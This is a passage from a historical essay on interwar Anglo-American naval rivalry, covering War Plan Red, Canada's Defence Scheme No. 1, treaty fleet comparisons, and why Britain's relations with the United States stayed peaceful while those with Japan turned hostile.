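| Bridgeheads opposite Buffalo, Detroit and Sault Ste. Marie | protect the Niagara power stations, industry and the canal used by ore ships |
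| Winnipeg | cut the Canadian Pacific Railway |
| Halifax, if practicable | deny Britain its ice-free port |
| Later: southern Ontario, Sudbury, Vancouver | take munitions plants, nickel mines and a naval base |

The final American plan left the decision to land at Halifax to the President, and allowed a landing only if circumstances made it practicable. The planners had at one stage intended to send 25,000 men there by sea, but Major found that in February 1929 the director of Military Intelligence advised against it because the Royal Navy would already be there to meet them. Popular accounts tend to open the war with this landing, as History News Network's *Behind Its Warm Front, the United States Made Cold Calculations to Subdue Canada* does.

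At sea, the US Navy's first duty was to guard the Panama Canal, since most of its fleet was in the Pacific and would have to pass through it to reach the Atlantic. The Navy would then cut off Britain's oil from Latin America and its wheat and meat from Canada and Argentina. If the Canadian campaign went well, the Marines would take Jamaica, the Bahamas, Bermuda, Trinidad, St Lucia and British Honduras. President Hoover had tried to buy three of these territories from Ramsay MacDonald the previous autumn. In the last phase, by Gleason's account, the Navy would raid British commerce around the world and attempt a distant blockade of the British Isles, hoping to exhaust Britain economically.

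The planners doubted that the United States could do all this. They admitted that Britain could cut five of America's ten main trade routes and contest two more. In the summer of 1930 the Regular Army had only 102,700 officers and men in the continental United States, and the planners called the Air Corps "only a very weak force". To fight the war to its end, the Army would have had to raise more than four million men.

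### Defence Scheme No. 1

Lieutenant-Colonel James Sutherland Brown, the Canadian army's director of military operations and intelligence, finished his plan on 12 April 1921. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Brown, James Sutherland* describes him as deeply suspicious of the United States. That spring he led senior officers on a reconnaissance through New York State, according to Legion Magazine.

Canada had almost no room to retreat, because most of its people, factories and railways were close to the border. In extracts reprinted on the website *From the Stacks*, he argued that Canada could gain that room only by attacking. Americans outnumbered Canadians twelve to one, and two to four million of them had recently served in the armed forces, so surprise was essential. Canadian "flying columns" would cross the border as soon as war began, and the main formations would follow within three or four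 days without waiting to reach full strength.

In the west, Canadian troops would occupy Seattle, Spokane and Portland. Troops from the prairies would take Fargo and then advance on Minneapolis and St Paul, to cut the railways to Lake Superior. Other forces would advance on Albany from Quebec and enter Maine from the Maritime provinces. Around the Great Lakes the Canadians would defend, except for raids to seize bridgeheads. Sutherland Brown wanted to gain time until troops arrived from Britain and the rest of the Empire, and did not expect these attacks to win the war.

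Sutherland Brown also counted on Japan, then Britain's ally. He had little doubt that it would join the war immediately, and hoped that it would follow its "traditional policy" of declaring war and attacking at the same moment. Two months earlier, Canada's Prime Minister, Arthur Meighen, had asked London to end the Japanese alliance. The army never fully disclosed the scheme to the Canadian government, so it is better evidence of Sutherland Brown's thinking than of Canadian policy. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia, General Andrew McNaughton, the chief of the general staff, dropped the scheme in 1931 because he knew the Americans would win such a war. Other accounts say he dropped it in 1928.

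### The main fleet to Bermuda

In July 1927, during the Geneva conference, the British ambassador, Sir Esme Howard, had lunch with Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce. They met to discuss how to persuade the public that an Anglo-American war was absurd, but they also discussed how each side would fight one. According to *anglo american war of 1928*, Hoover thought Canada would stay neutral and each side would only attack the other's Atlantic trade. Both men assumed that neither country would risk sending its battle fleet across the ocean. But the American plan approved during Hoover's presidency treated Canada as an enemy, and the Admiralty intended to send its main fleet across the Atlantic.

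The naval historian Christopher Bell pieced together the Admiralty's ideas about war with the United States in "Thinking the Unthinkable" (1997) and a later book. The Admiralty had no hope of invading the United States, and it did not want to defend Canada on land. In October 1919 it warned that sending an army there would commit the Empire to "an unlimited land war" in which the Americans would have every advantage of distance and supply. It believed that losing Canada would not be fatal to Britain. It also thought a blockade of the American coast would work too slowly.

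Waiting in home waters for the American fleet was no better, because it would leave the Empire's trade exposed, and if a stronger American fleet reached the British Isles, it could cut off their supplies and quickly force a surrender. The Admiralty therefore preferred to base its main fleet in the western Atlantic, probably at Bermuda, and seek battle from there. Other ships in Canada and the West Indies would protect British trade and attack American shipping. The navy would bombard coastal bases and make small landings, while troops from India and Australia helped capture Manila.

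The officers hoped at best for a stalemate that would make the war unpopular in America and lead to a negotiated peace. Bell thinks the Admiralty concluded from this that if British sea power could not decisively defeat a major navy outside Europe, Britain would have to avoid war with that country "at almost any cost" (quoted in *Another Look at History*, Halpern's 2002 review of Bell's book). Bell considers this judgement sound, and it applied to Japan as well as to the United States.

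The American, Canadian and British ideas did not fit together. The Americans prepared to meet a huge British army in Canada, and Sutherland Brown's scheme depended on that army arriving, but the Admiralty did not want to send it. Both navies also had uses for Bermuda. Each side's plans are therefore a poor guide to what the other would have done, though the American plans show how highly American officers rated British strength.

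### Red and Orange

The US Navy put far more work into War Plan Orange, its plan for a war with Japan. According to the Hoover Institution, the Naval War College still measured its games against the British fleet soon after the First World War, but later games were explicitly about Orange. It says the month-long "Big Game" that ended each year's course usually simulated all or part of a war with Japan. In 1927, the year of the Geneva quarrel, the college's president told students that what they did in that game would shape the rest of their careers.

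Commander Holloway Frost's work shows the change. In September 1919 he lectured to Army staff students on "The Red Plan", telling them that Britain was the only country left that could fight the United States. A year later he and two colleagues published a pamphlet setting out a naval campaign across the Pacific to defeat Japan. The Hoover Institution calls the pamphlet an important basis for the later war games. War College staff umpired the Fleet Problems, the Navy's large exercises at sea, and carried ideas from the games into the fleet.

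British exercises also shifted their focus from the United States to Japan. On the Atlantic Fleet's spring cruise of 1921, *Hood* and *Repulse* played American battlecruisers trying to intercept the fleet. By January 1922 the fleet was practising escorting a mobile base of the kind it would need against Japan. In March 1928 more than 80 ships rehearsed a campaign to reach Hong Kong and Singapore before they fell.

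The United States also held exercises for War Plan Red, but they were mostly on land and came late. *A 1935 US Plan for Invasion of Canada* (Rudmin, 1995) describes manoeuvres in August 1935 in which 36,000 American troops gathered near the border south of Ottawa and rehearsed a motorised invasion. The following winter the First Army simulated the ground campaign against Halifax. The document that Rudmin reprints as an invasion plan is a study, by two officers at the Army War College, of Canada's critical areas and the best approaches to them. Much of it is about railways, harbours and ice.

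Neither plan had its own budget, so spending on them can be compared only by looking at what the services bought and where they put it. The US Navy kept its main fleet on the Pacific coast to deter Japan, even though this would make a war against Britain harder to fight. The War College games also encouraged it to invest in aircraft carriers. The cruisers that Congress authorised in 1929 are harder to assign to either plan. The Navy demanded them citing parity with Britain, but their long range also suited a Pacific war.

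The closest the United States came to spending money on War Plan Red was a proposal for air bases. Rudmin writes that in February 1935 the War Department arranged a $57 million appropriation for three bases near the Canadian border, from which aircraft could make surprise attacks on Canadian airfields. He cites committee hearings on two bills, which are good evidence that officers wanted the bases but not that Congress paid for them. Officers asking for new airfields also had reason to mention Canada, since it was the obvious place from which an enemy could bomb American industry.

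### Suspicion or routine?

Gleason argues that Red grew out of real suspicion after the First World War, and he has strong evidence from the Navy's own papers. Many other historians treat the plan as a curiosity. Steven Ross of the Naval War College, one of several writers Gleason disputes, wrote that it lacked "serious political rationale" and was useful mainly as practice for a big war, and another writer suggested that it gave colonels and captains something to do.

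In early October 1918, the US Navy's planners in Washington still thought that the most likely enemies were Germany, Austria and Japan together. Within months, its planning staff in London was writing that any addition to the American fleet had to be made "with reference to Great Britain as a possible enemy". These officers thought war unlikely, partly because Britain depended on American commerce and Canada was vulnerable to American attack. But they thought American competition might push Britain into fighting for its trade, and they remembered how Britain had treated neutral shipping. In April 1919, Admiral Benson's advisers told President Wilson that every great commercial rival of the British Empire had ended up at war with it and lost.

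More than a decade later, War Plan Red repeated this argument about trade in its assumed cause of war. That supports Gleason's claim about where the plan came from, but his detailed evidence stops in 1919, before the Army had begun serious work on it. The officers' suspicion of Britain in the early memoranda may have been sincere, but it also helped them argue for more ships. The Navy wanted to finish its 1916 building programme after Germany's defeat, and only Britain's fleet was large enough to justify doing so.

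Americans drew up some plans against Canada without a quarrel to prompt them. Mahan war-gamed an attack on Halifax in 1890. The U.S. Navy's *The United States Plans Invasion of Nova Scotia, Canada* reproduces another plan, written by Naval War College students in 1894. American Heritage's *The War That Never Was* (2024) describes how an Army engineer in Kansas City, asked in 1919 to consider the defence of North Dakota, recommended invading Canada from that state and from Montana.

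The evidence is mixed on whether the planners worked faster when relations were bad and slower when they improved, as they should have if suspicion was driving them. Most of the drafting took place between 1927 and 1930, so the failure at Geneva may have sped it up. Yet in February 1928, with a bill for 71 new warships before Congress, an Army spokesman on the plan called war with Britain "highly improbable in the near future". And the two secretaries approved Red just after the London treaty settled the cruiser dispute.

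The Army also had a reason to study Red that was unrelated to British intentions. In 1928 it had adopted a mobilisation plan for 4.6 million men, and only a hypothetical war with an enemy as large as the British Empire could test it. Major thinks Red was little more than a way to test that plan. The Navy had lost interest by then. One of its senior planners wrote in May 1939 that Red had been "largely useless work", although this was easier to say when war with Germany was close.

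On the evidence so far, Gleason is right about the Navy in 1919, and his opponents are closer to the truth about War Plan Red in 1930. Churchill's private remark in 1927 that war was not unthinkable shows that the idea was not confined to staff officers, but it does not make Red a sign that war was near. Evidence about people outside the planning staffs would help most. If Hoover or his service secretaries discussed Red as a war they might have to fight, if the Army asked Congress for men because of it, or if either country moved ships or troops because of the crisis of 1928–29, the plan was more than an exercise. If the same officers worked just as hard on plans for wars that nobody expected, the case that Red was routine would be stronger.

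The Army and Navy made small revisions to Red in May 1935. According to Rudmin, a 1934 amendment had authorised the first use of poison gas. On 1 May 1936 the Army staff gave the plan low priority, and in October the Chief of Staff declared it obsolete and ordered that nobody revise or replace it. He had also cut the Army's mobilisation targets that year, which removed one reason for keeping the plan. In January 1938 one American general wrote that events since 1933 had made the idea of war with Britain nonsensical. German influence was growing in Latin America, and the United States would need at least Britain's benevolent neutrality to defend the hemisphere.

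## Were the two navies ever really equal?

The American officers who finished War Plan Red in 1930 rated British naval strength very highly, although the London treaty had just declared the two navies equal. They had some reason to, because the treaties only set limits on what each country could own, and neither fleet matched its limits exactly. Britain had several times as many cruisers as the United States, while the Americans had about twice as many destroyers and submarines, nearly all of them left over from the First World War.

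### Ships in service

The table gives numbers of ships, with Britain, including the Dominions, first in each pair. The 1923 and 1930 figures come from *The Royal Navy, 1922-1930* (DesRosiers, 1966). By 1923 the lists no longer included the ships condemned under the Washington Treaty. The 1935 figures come from an official British comparison of fleets, summarised in *Naval Strength* (Papers Past). They cover only post-war cruisers, destroyers and submarines, including those under construction.

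| Britain / United States | 1923 | 1930 | 1935, post-war ships only | Limit for the end of 1936 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 22 / 18 | 20 / 18 | – | 15 / 15 |
| Aircraft carriers | 4 / 1 | 8 / 3 | – | 135,000 tons each |
| Cruisers | 48 / 9 | 54 / 14 | 32 / 37 | 339,000 / 323,500 tons |
| Destroyers and flotilla leaders | 202 / 317 | 150 / 309 | 67 / 46 | 150,000 tons each |
| Submarines | 66 / 104 | 53 / 122 | 37 / 26 | 52,700 tons each |

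DesRosiers gives the United States 32 cruisers in 1929 but 14 in 1930, probably because some lists included old armoured cruisers. The lower number fits better with the totals that A. V. Alexander, the First Lord of the Admiralty, gave the Commons in Hansard's *Naval Armaments*. The next table compares his totals with those the US Navy Department published seven months after the treaties expired, as reported in Papers Past's *The Leading Navies* (1937).

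| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 1930 | 286 ships, 1,252,898 tons | 457 ships, 1,204,457 tons |
| Most the treaties allowed at the end of 1936 | 1,151,450 tons | 1,139,200 tons |
| July 1937 | 285 ships, 1,216,398 tons | 325 ships, 1,083,330 tons |

Alexander's 1930 tonnages are "normal" ones, which include some fuel, so they are higher than treaty tonnages, but they still allow a fair comparison of the two navies in that year. Britain was 4 per cent ahead. The treaties would have reduced its lead to 1 per cent. In July 1937 the lead was 12 per cent, because the Americans had been getting rid of old ships faster than they finished new ones.

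Age was the main American weakness. A ship became over-age when the treaties allowed its owner to replace it, which for most wartime destroyers was after twelve years. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Genesis Modern Navy* (1966), the US Navy had 372 ships at the end of 1933, and 288 of them were over-age, including practically all its destroyers and submarines. The other 84 came to 708,550 tons, or 60 per cent of the 1,186,000 tons that the article gives as the American allowance. (Alexander's figure is lower because the article uses the eventual battleship ceiling of 525,000 tons, which the United States never reached.)

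The American fleet looks stronger if its old destroyers are counted. An article quoted in Papers Past's *The American Fleet* in January 1930 pointed out that American destroyers carried twice as many torpedo tubes as British ones, and put their total torpedo power at almost three times Britain's. But all except 16 of those destroyers would be over-age by the end of 1936.

Britain also fell short of its limits. In 1930 it had six aircraft carriers, not counting two seaplane carriers that the table includes. By DesRosiers' list, the six came to about 112,000 tons, 23,000 tons below its allowance. More than thirty of Britain's 54 cruisers had entered service by 1919. Its 67 post-war destroyers in 1935, some of them unfinished, would have filled only two-thirds of the destroyer limit even at 1,500 tons each. Hall finds that both navies stayed well below their limits in the smaller classes until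 the last years of the treaties. This is true of modern ships, but 309 old American destroyers would have come to twice the limit even at 1,000 tons each.

Capital ships were the only class in which both navies kept to the limit, because the treaty had set it below what they already had. Even there, which navy was stronger depended on the measure. In December 1922 Leopold Amery, then First Lord, told the Commons that the United States would have five capital ships designed after Jutland, two of them still under construction, against Britain's one, *Hood* (Hansard, 1922). The following year the U.S. Naval Institute's *Professional Notes* pointed out that once Britain finished its two new battleships, it would have 15 ships with 15- or 16-inch guns, while the United States would have three with guns larger than 14-inch. By the early 1930s each navy had 15 capital ships, but the Americans had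 over 35 per cent more heavy guns. StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* puts the American advantage in weight of fire at only 10 per cent, because the British guns were larger.

### Congress and the treaty fleet

Between the Washington conference and the start of 1929, the United States laid down or voted money for 11 warships, not counting small river gunboats. Britain's figure was 74 and Japan's 125. These numbers come from the Senate debate on the London treaty, and *The Decline and Renaissance of the Navy, 1922-1944* (Walsh, 1944) repeats them. David Walsh, a Massachusetts senator who had long wanted a larger navy, asked the Senate in 1930 to endorse substantially completing the treaty fleet by the end of 1936. The Senate voted him down, though the treaty's supporters promised to help build up to the limits later.

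In May 1932 the US Senate voted 44 to 21 for a bill authorising the navy to build to treaty strength, with four new carriers and replacements for the old destroyers and submarines. The House of Representatives took no action on it.

Hall explains why both governments were slow to build. Neither expected a war soon, and ships built in a crisis would be worth more than ships worn out by years of peacetime service. Each new conference might also lower the limits, which gave treasuries a good argument for waiting. But a large warship takes years to build, and shipyards without orders lose the ability to build one.

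The first large sum for a treaty fleet came in 1933, when President Franklin Roosevelt set aside $238 million for the navy from a general fund that Congress had granted him to relieve unemployment. The money paid for 32 ships, most of them replacements. In January 1934 Carl Vinson, chairman of the House Naval Affairs Committee, introduced a bill to bring the whole navy up to the treaty limits. Senator Park Trammell supported the bill, and it became law on 27 March as the Vinson-Trammell Act. According to Columbia University's *The New Deal Yard, 1933*, the act authorised 65 destroyers, 30 submarines, one aircraft carrier and 1,184 naval aircraft, to be started within three years and completed by 1942.

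Congress had now adopted the treaty limits as a target and committed itself to replacing aging ships, but it had not yet provided any money. In *Statement Regarding the Signing of the Vinson Navy Bill*, Roosevelt (1934) stressed that this was "not a law for the construction of a single additional United States warship", and that future Congresses would decide whether to carry it out. He also hoped that the 1935 conference would agree on further reductions. Going by the dates in Shipscribe's *Naval Vessel Programs and Legislation*, money for the first ships under the act followed on 19 June.

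By then the limits had two and a half years to run. Walsh complained that when they expired, the other powers had kept up their treaty strength and only the United States had not. He was right about his own country, but Britain had also fallen short, with old cruisers and too few destroyers.

### Two verdicts

Hall argues that equal fleets could not mean equal power, because the two countries needed their ships for different things. Britain had to keep its sea routes open in every ocean and faced a possible threat from every important navy. The United States faced no threat in its own hemisphere, had one major commitment outside it, in the Far East, and could move its fleet between oceans through the Panama Canal. Equal fleets therefore meant "the granting of strategic superiority to the United States".

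Lisio (2014) comes close to the opposite conclusion in *British Naval Supremacy and Anglo-American Antagonisms, 1914–1930*. He argues that the United States was on its way to supremacy but offered equality instead, and that Britain used the conferences of the 1920s to stay dominant. John Ferris, quoted by Szudarek, similarly judged that Britain had lost its position only in principle.

Some arithmetic helps to decide between them. Hall names five areas where Britain permanently kept ships: the West Indies, the South Atlantic, the Indian Ocean, the Persian Gulf and the South Pacific. Suppose each area needed three cruisers, and Britain also had to leave six capital ships in the Mediterranean, as it did in 1920, when the other fourteen in full commission were in the Atlantic. Suppose the United States, on the same rough basis, had to detach three cruisers and no capital ships. The first and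 third columns below are based on the actual fleets of 1930. The others are based on the treaty limits for 1936, with 50 British and 35 American cruisers, and on the assumption that the detached cruisers are of average size for their navy.

| | Capital ships, 1930 | Capital ships, 1936 limits | Cruisers, 1930 | Cruiser tonnage, 1936 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, total | 20 | 15 | 54 | 339,000 |
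| detached | 6 | 6 | 15 | 101,700 |
| **left for one theatre** | **14** | **9** | **39** | **237,300** |
| United States, total | 18 | 15 | 14 | 323,500 |
| detached | 0 | 0 | 3 | 27,700 |
| **left for one theatre** | **18** | **15** | **11** | **295,800** |

After both navies had detached ships to their stations in 1930, Britain would have had more than three times as many cruisers left as the United States. Under the treaty limits for 1936, the Americans would have had 25 per cent more cruiser tonnage left. The exact number of ships on each station hardly affects this comparison. In 1930 Britain could have detached 43 cruisers and still matched the Americans with the rest. At the 1936 limits, it would have lost its lead in tonnage when it detached a seventh cruiser.

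War would have stretched the British cruisers further. Under the Admiralty's 1927 formula, a fleet of 15 battleships needed 25 cruisers, half of the 50 that Britain accepted in 1930. That would have left 25 to protect trade, and each cruiser on patrol would have had to watch about 4,400 miles of route instead of 2,500.

The capital-ship columns support Hall even in 1930, but only if Britain could not have recalled its Mediterranean ships. In the 1920s it probably could have, because Germany was disarmed and Britain's quarrels with France and Italy were not the kind that lead to war. With all twenty ships together, Britain was slightly ahead. After 1933 it was much harder for Britain to leave European waters, and it had nine capital ships left for the Far East, as many as the treaties allowed Japan.

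The arithmetic also holds only if the United States could put its whole fleet in one ocean, which it could do only while it had no enemy in the other. If it had gone to war with Britain and kept nine capital ships in the Pacific to match Japan's, it would have had six left to face Britain's nine. The strategic superiority Hall describes was a greater freedom to concentrate against a third country. It depended partly on Britain remaining friendly and did not guarantee victory over Britain.

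### What tonnage leaves out

Bases mattered as much as numbers. Britain had them near most of the world's narrow seas, which made its small cruisers useful far from home. In the Pacific, neither country was well placed. The nearest American base to Japan was Pearl Harbor, which Hall puts 4,000 miles away. Britain's base at Singapore was not complete until 1937, by which time the situation in Europe kept the fleet from going there. American shore installations were also short of money. According to an account from the Navy Department Library, Congress voted nothing for naval public works in 1935, so the navy had to use what was left of earlier appropriations and its share of relief funds.

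Britain could arm liners from its merchant fleet as auxiliary cruisers, as the Americans had complained at Geneva. But the fleet also gave an enemy more to attack, which makes it hard to count simply as added British strength.

The pause in building did more lasting damage to British shipyards than to American ones. By the end of the 1920s one combine, Vickers-Armstrong, was Britain's only remaining supplier of naval guns and armour. Some yards turned almost entirely to merchant ships and others shut down. Hall thinks American builders suffered less because fewer of them had specialised in warships and more orders came in during the 1920s. The claim about orders is hard to reconcile with Walsh's count of 11 American warships against Britain's 74, unless the orders were mainly for merchant ships. But the United States also began rearming in 1933, two years before Britain.

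The United States pulled ahead in naval aviation despite having fewer carriers. By DesRosiers' figures, Britain's Fleet Air Arm received about £1.1 million in 1929–30, or 1.9 per cent of naval spending. The Vinson-Trammell Act alone authorised more than a thousand American aircraft. *The United States Navy*, a January 1938 newspaper survey on Papers Past, called the American carrier force "easily the world's best". The tonnage figures do not show this lead because the treaties limited carriers but not their aircraft.

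### Which verdict fits which years

Ferris and Lisio are right about cruisers in the 1920s. A navy with 48 cruisers against nine, or 54 against 14, could patrol trade routes and enforce a blockade on a scale the other could not approach, whatever the battleship ratio. It is less clear that diplomacy produced this dominance. Britain had inherited most of those cruisers from the war, and by April 1925 it had laid down only five since the Armistice, while the United States had laid down ten (Hansard, 1925). Britain then built heavily, as the Washington treaty allowed, while Congress did not, which supports Lisio. But the failure at Geneva led to the American cruiser programme, which was bad for British supremacy, whatever the Admiralty had wanted from the conference.

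Between 1930 and 1934, Hall's verdict fits the treaty better than it fits the two navies. Britain had accepted limits that would give the Americans the advantage he describes, but Congress had not yet paid for the ships.

The term "parity" fits the two navies from about 1935. The United States then had 37 post-war cruisers built or under construction to Britain's 32, and Germany and Italy were tying down more of the British fleet. The Literary Digest (1937) described the American fleet as "on par, if not superior". But to say that Britain had "ceded supremacy" is too strong. By the Navy Department's count in July 1937, Britain had more tonnage in service and was building five battleships to America's two and 21 cruisers to its ten. It had, however, lost the ability to send a superior fleet wherever it chose, as much because of Germany, Italy and Japan as because of the treaties.

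The gap between treaty parity and the actual fleets may have helped to keep the peace for a while. American politicians could tell voters that they had won equality without asking for the money to build the ships. British ministers gave up the claim to supremacy, but Britain still had most of the cruisers. Hall notes that in 1929 the two countries were close to a cruiser race that would have taken both well above the London limits, and that the treaty let them keep roughly the ships they had. If the Americans had built their full allowance at once, British admirals would have found it harder to accept 50 cruisers.

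But the gap had also caused trouble, since the Americans had set out to end Britain's lead in cruisers. And the two navies began to work closely together after America started building in 1934, which suggests that peace had not depended on its failure to build. In December 1936 Britain used the escalator clause to keep five over-age cruisers it would otherwise have had to scrap, and Papers Past's *British Naval Strength* reported that Washington was neither surprised nor offended. By then each government worried more about other countries' ships.

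The American failure to build had its clearest effect in the Pacific, where Japan kept its fleet at or near its limits throughout. Japan was entitled to 63 per cent of the American tonnage in 1936, but in July 1937 it had 69 per cent.

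## Why did rivalry with America stay peaceful while relations with Japan turned hostile?

Japan signed both naval treaties, and in the 1920s it was an easier partner for Britain than the United States was. It had been Britain's ally for two decades and had tried to mediate at Geneva. By 1936 the two relationships had reversed. That year the US Army declared War Plan Red (its plan for war with Britain) obsolete, and by then Japanese planners had identified the British Empire as an enemy to prepare for, according to Farrell's *Going their separate ways*.

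The main difference was that Britain and Japan came to want incompatible things in China, while the United States wanted nothing there, or anywhere else, that Britain would have fought to keep. Japan left the naval treaties partly for this reason and partly because its civilian governments lost control of the navy after 1930.

### The ratio in Tokyo

Japan's naval staff had wanted a fleet 70 per cent as large as the American one. Its planners assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would have to be about 1.5 times the size of the defender's. With a 70 per cent ratio, the American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's, and Japan could expect to hold, but at 60 per cent it would be 1.67 times the size. Admiral Kato Tomosaburo accepted 60 per cent at Washington because he thought Japan could not afford a race with the United States. Officers who agreed with him formed what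 later became known as the Treaty Faction. Their opponents, the Fleet Faction, gathered around Admiral Kato Kanji. Hall writes that Japan was the only signatory in which the naval treaties themselves had a significant effect on domestic politics.

The quarrel became public in 1930. The Cabinet of Hamaguchi Osachi accepted the London terms over the objections of the naval staff and its chief, Kato Kanji. Kato's supporters argued that the emperor alone commanded the fleet, so the Cabinet had no right to settle its size against the staff's advice. Hamaguchi got the treaty ratified, but had to promise the navy more money. A nationalist shot him that November, and he died the following year.

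The Japanese navy was also cheating. It declared its newest heavy cruisers at 10,000 tons, but they reportedly displaced about 3,000 tons more. Its building programmes of 1931 and 1934 included many ships due for completion in 1937, just after the treaties expired.

In September 1931 officers of the Kwantung Army, the Japanese force stationed in Manchuria, provoked a conflict there, and the army then occupied the region. Serious fighting at Shanghai followed in January 1932. In May naval officers murdered the Prime Minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, and party government ended. During 1933 the navy forced senior officers who had backed the London treaty into early retirement. New regulations gave the chief of the naval staff full responsibility for the size and make-up of the fleet, so no Cabinet could again overrule the naval staff on these matters, as Hamaguchi's had.

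By the end of 1933 Japan was only 600 tons below its treaty limit, while the United States was 157,280 tons below its own. Japan had roughly matched the Americans in practice by building nearly all the tonnage it was allowed. Roosevelt's new ships would restore the American lead, and Japan could not legally respond.

### Chamberlain's case for Tokyo

Early in 1934 Neville Chamberlain, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, tried to turn British policy back towards Japan, mainly because Britain could not afford to arm against both Germany and Japan, and Germany was closer. Sir Warren Fisher, his senior official, wanted Britain to negotiate with Tokyo alone before the next naval conference and to tell Washington that the ratio system was finished. Fisher called the Americans "totally unreliable". The head of the British Army had recently told Maurice Hankey that he "would rather fight the Americans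 than anybody else".

The Admiralty disagreed. Admiral Ernle Chatfield, the First Sea Lord, pointed out that Japan expanded its navy in response to American building. If Britain released the Americans from their limit, they would build more, Japan would follow, and the Japanese fleet would come closer in size to Britain's. Britain's lead over Japan therefore depended on keeping parity with the United States. In March 1934 Chatfield proposed that the British fleet should match Japan's plus that of the strongest navy in Europe. He did not count the American fleet, just as British ministers had not counted it before 1914.

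In June Chamberlain told his colleagues that Britain must postpone its plan to send a battle fleet to the Far East. He wanted to cut the navy's five-year building programme from £67 million to £55.5 million. He argued that a British deterrent would not be ready until 1938, and that by 1939 Japan could have built enough ships to offset it. Most ministers opposed him on the Far East.

Chamberlain tried again in August, when he was acting Prime Minister. According to a dispatch from Tokyo, Hirota Koki, the Foreign Minister, had said Japan would gladly sign non-aggression pacts with Britain and America. Chamberlain asked why Britain was not pursuing this. Foreign Office officials replied that a pact would offend the United States, China and the Soviet Union, that the Dominions would probably dislike it, and that Japan would never agree to the guarantees for China that a pact ought to contain.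 Robert Craigie, alone among them, thought a pact might serve as "political camouflage" that would let Japan accept naval limits.

On 25 September the Cabinet told its ambassador to sound out Hirota, who was friendly but vague. The ambassador concluded that Hirota would welcome the end of naval limits and wanted a pact only after the naval talks had failed. By October Chamberlain had retreated. He and Sir John Simon, the Foreign Secretary, wrote in a joint paper that any agreement must protect China and, if possible, include the United States.

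Trotter (1974) writes in *Tentative Steps for an Anglo-Japanese Rapprochement in 1934* that the Japanese government could not risk renewing the treaties, while the British could not risk losing them. Trotter's notes date Tokyo's decision on its naval policy to 7 September, more than two weeks before the British Cabinet acted. Hirota said at the time that Japan had to end the treaties "no matter how much the powers agree to our proposals". Chamberlain was probably right that Britain could not fight Germany and Japan together, but by then nothing he could offer on ships would have kept Japan in the treaties.

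### Japan leaves

By June 1934 every Japanese naval officer of captain's rank or above had signed a petition against the Washington treaty. A naval envoy told the American attaché in Tokyo that no delegate who accepted the existing ratio "could return to Japan to live".

When talks with Japan opened in London in October, its delegates proposed a "common upper limit", a single ceiling for every navy. They also wanted to abolish battleships, aircraft carriers and heavy cruisers as offensive weapons but keep submarines, which they called defensive. Without the abolished ships, no country would have had a fleet able to cross the Pacific and fight Japan. Britain planned to offer a compromise that gave all the powers equal status but had each "voluntarily" announce a building programme that would roughly preserve the old ratio.

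Simon told the Americans that Japan was asking for more than a change in a naval treaty. According to the State Department record, he thought Japan's demand would end "the whole system on which Pacific peace had been built up". He had asked the Japanese ambassador about the clause that froze British and American bases in the western Pacific, and the ambassador thought, unofficially, that Japan would like to keep it.

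On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty at the end of 1936. It attended the second London conference but walked out in January 1936 when the other powers rejected the common upper limit.

### China

A cause can explain why the two relationships ended differently only if it differed between them and was present before they diverged. The years to explain are 1919 to 1930 for the United States, when the naval quarrel was at its worst but never led to fighting, and 1927 to 1936 for Japan.

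In 1902 British and Japanese aims in China were compatible. Britain's interests were mostly in the Yangtze valley and around Canton, and Japan's were north of the Great Wall. China's revolution of 1911 and Japan's demands of 1915 upset this arrangement. In 1922 nine powers, including Britain, Japan and the United States, signed a treaty to respect China's territory, but Japan still believed that geography and economic need gave it a special position there. Farrell calls Britain a "satisfied power", which wanted no more territory and feared disorder above all.

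Farrell dates the split between Britain and Japan to 1927. The Chinese Nationalists were fighting their way north to unify the country, and in January a crowd overran the British-run enclave at Hankow. Britain sent an infantry division to protect the foreign settlement at Shanghai and hoped that Japan, which was much closer, would send more troops. The chiefs of staff were willing to put a British brigade under Japanese command, but Tokyo declined and said the British were overreacting. London believed Japan had refused in order to leave Britain facing Chinese anger alone. Farrell thinks the refusal came mainly from confusion in Tokyo, because a banking crisis was about to bring down the government. A year later, when Japanese troops clashed with the Nationalists in the north, Tokyo asked the other powers for solidarity, but Britain kept out.

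The United States had behaved in much the same way at Shanghai. President Coolidge's administration thought the British force premature and allowed its own marines only to keep order inside the settlement. That summer it quarrelled with Britain at Geneva over cruisers. But British planners did not see the United States as a threat to Britain's position in China, because the Americans wanted trade there, not territory. In 1928 the head of the British Army asked to keep troops in China to make Japan hesitate.

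The United States had no serious territorial dispute with Britain after the Alaska settlement of 1903. Hoover tried to buy Bermuda in 1929 but accepted Britain's refusal. This difference between American and Japanese aims existed before Britain's relations with the two countries diverged, and it fits the timing better than any other cause. On 7 December 1941, just after the attack on Pearl Harbor began, Japan handed the Americans a note explaining why it was ending negotiations. The note, which Capistrano quotes, called the system set up by the nine-power treaty on China "the chief factor responsible for the present predicament of East Asia".

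Even so, the dispute over China explains the hostility better than it explains the war. Britain did not use force over Manchuria, and Hall argues that Japanese expansion in China need not have led to war with the Western naval powers. In his view, it did because the war in Europe made the East Indies a more tempting target than Siberia or the rest of China.

### Canada, trade and debt

Britain would have struggled to defend Canada in a war with the United States, so it had good reason to avoid one. But Hong Kong was almost as hard to defend against Japan, and the Washington treaty forbade Britain to fortify it further. Exposure made Britain cautious in both cases but did not make the stronger neighbour peaceful, so Canada's vulnerability cannot explain why the United States left Canada alone while Japan took Hong Kong.

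Britain did depend economically on the United States in a way it did not depend on Japan. The United States was Britain's largest trading partner, the largest destination for its overseas investment and its main foreign creditor. Britain would also need American factories in another great war. Hall concludes that Britain had to keep American goodwill whatever that required, including giving up command of the sea. This dependence began during the First World War, well before the cruiser quarrel.

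Japan also depended on imports for many of its raw materials, including large amounts from India and Australia, but Japanese expansionists responded by trying to seize supplies of their own. Britain could not end its dependence on the United States by conquest, which is probably why that dependence restrained it.

### Kinship and democracy

Kupchan, in *How Enemies Become Friends*, argues that lasting peace between rivals usually rests on three conditions: governments that can bind themselves to restraint, societies with compatible social orders, and peoples who feel culturally alike. He uses "culture" mainly to mean ethnicity, race and religion, and thinks a shared language matters much less. In his account, British leaders made a lasting friend of America and not of Japan partly because they could readily draw on a story of Anglo-Saxon unity. Political reform in Britain also helped by weakening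 the aristocracy, which had been a stronghold of anti-American feeling.

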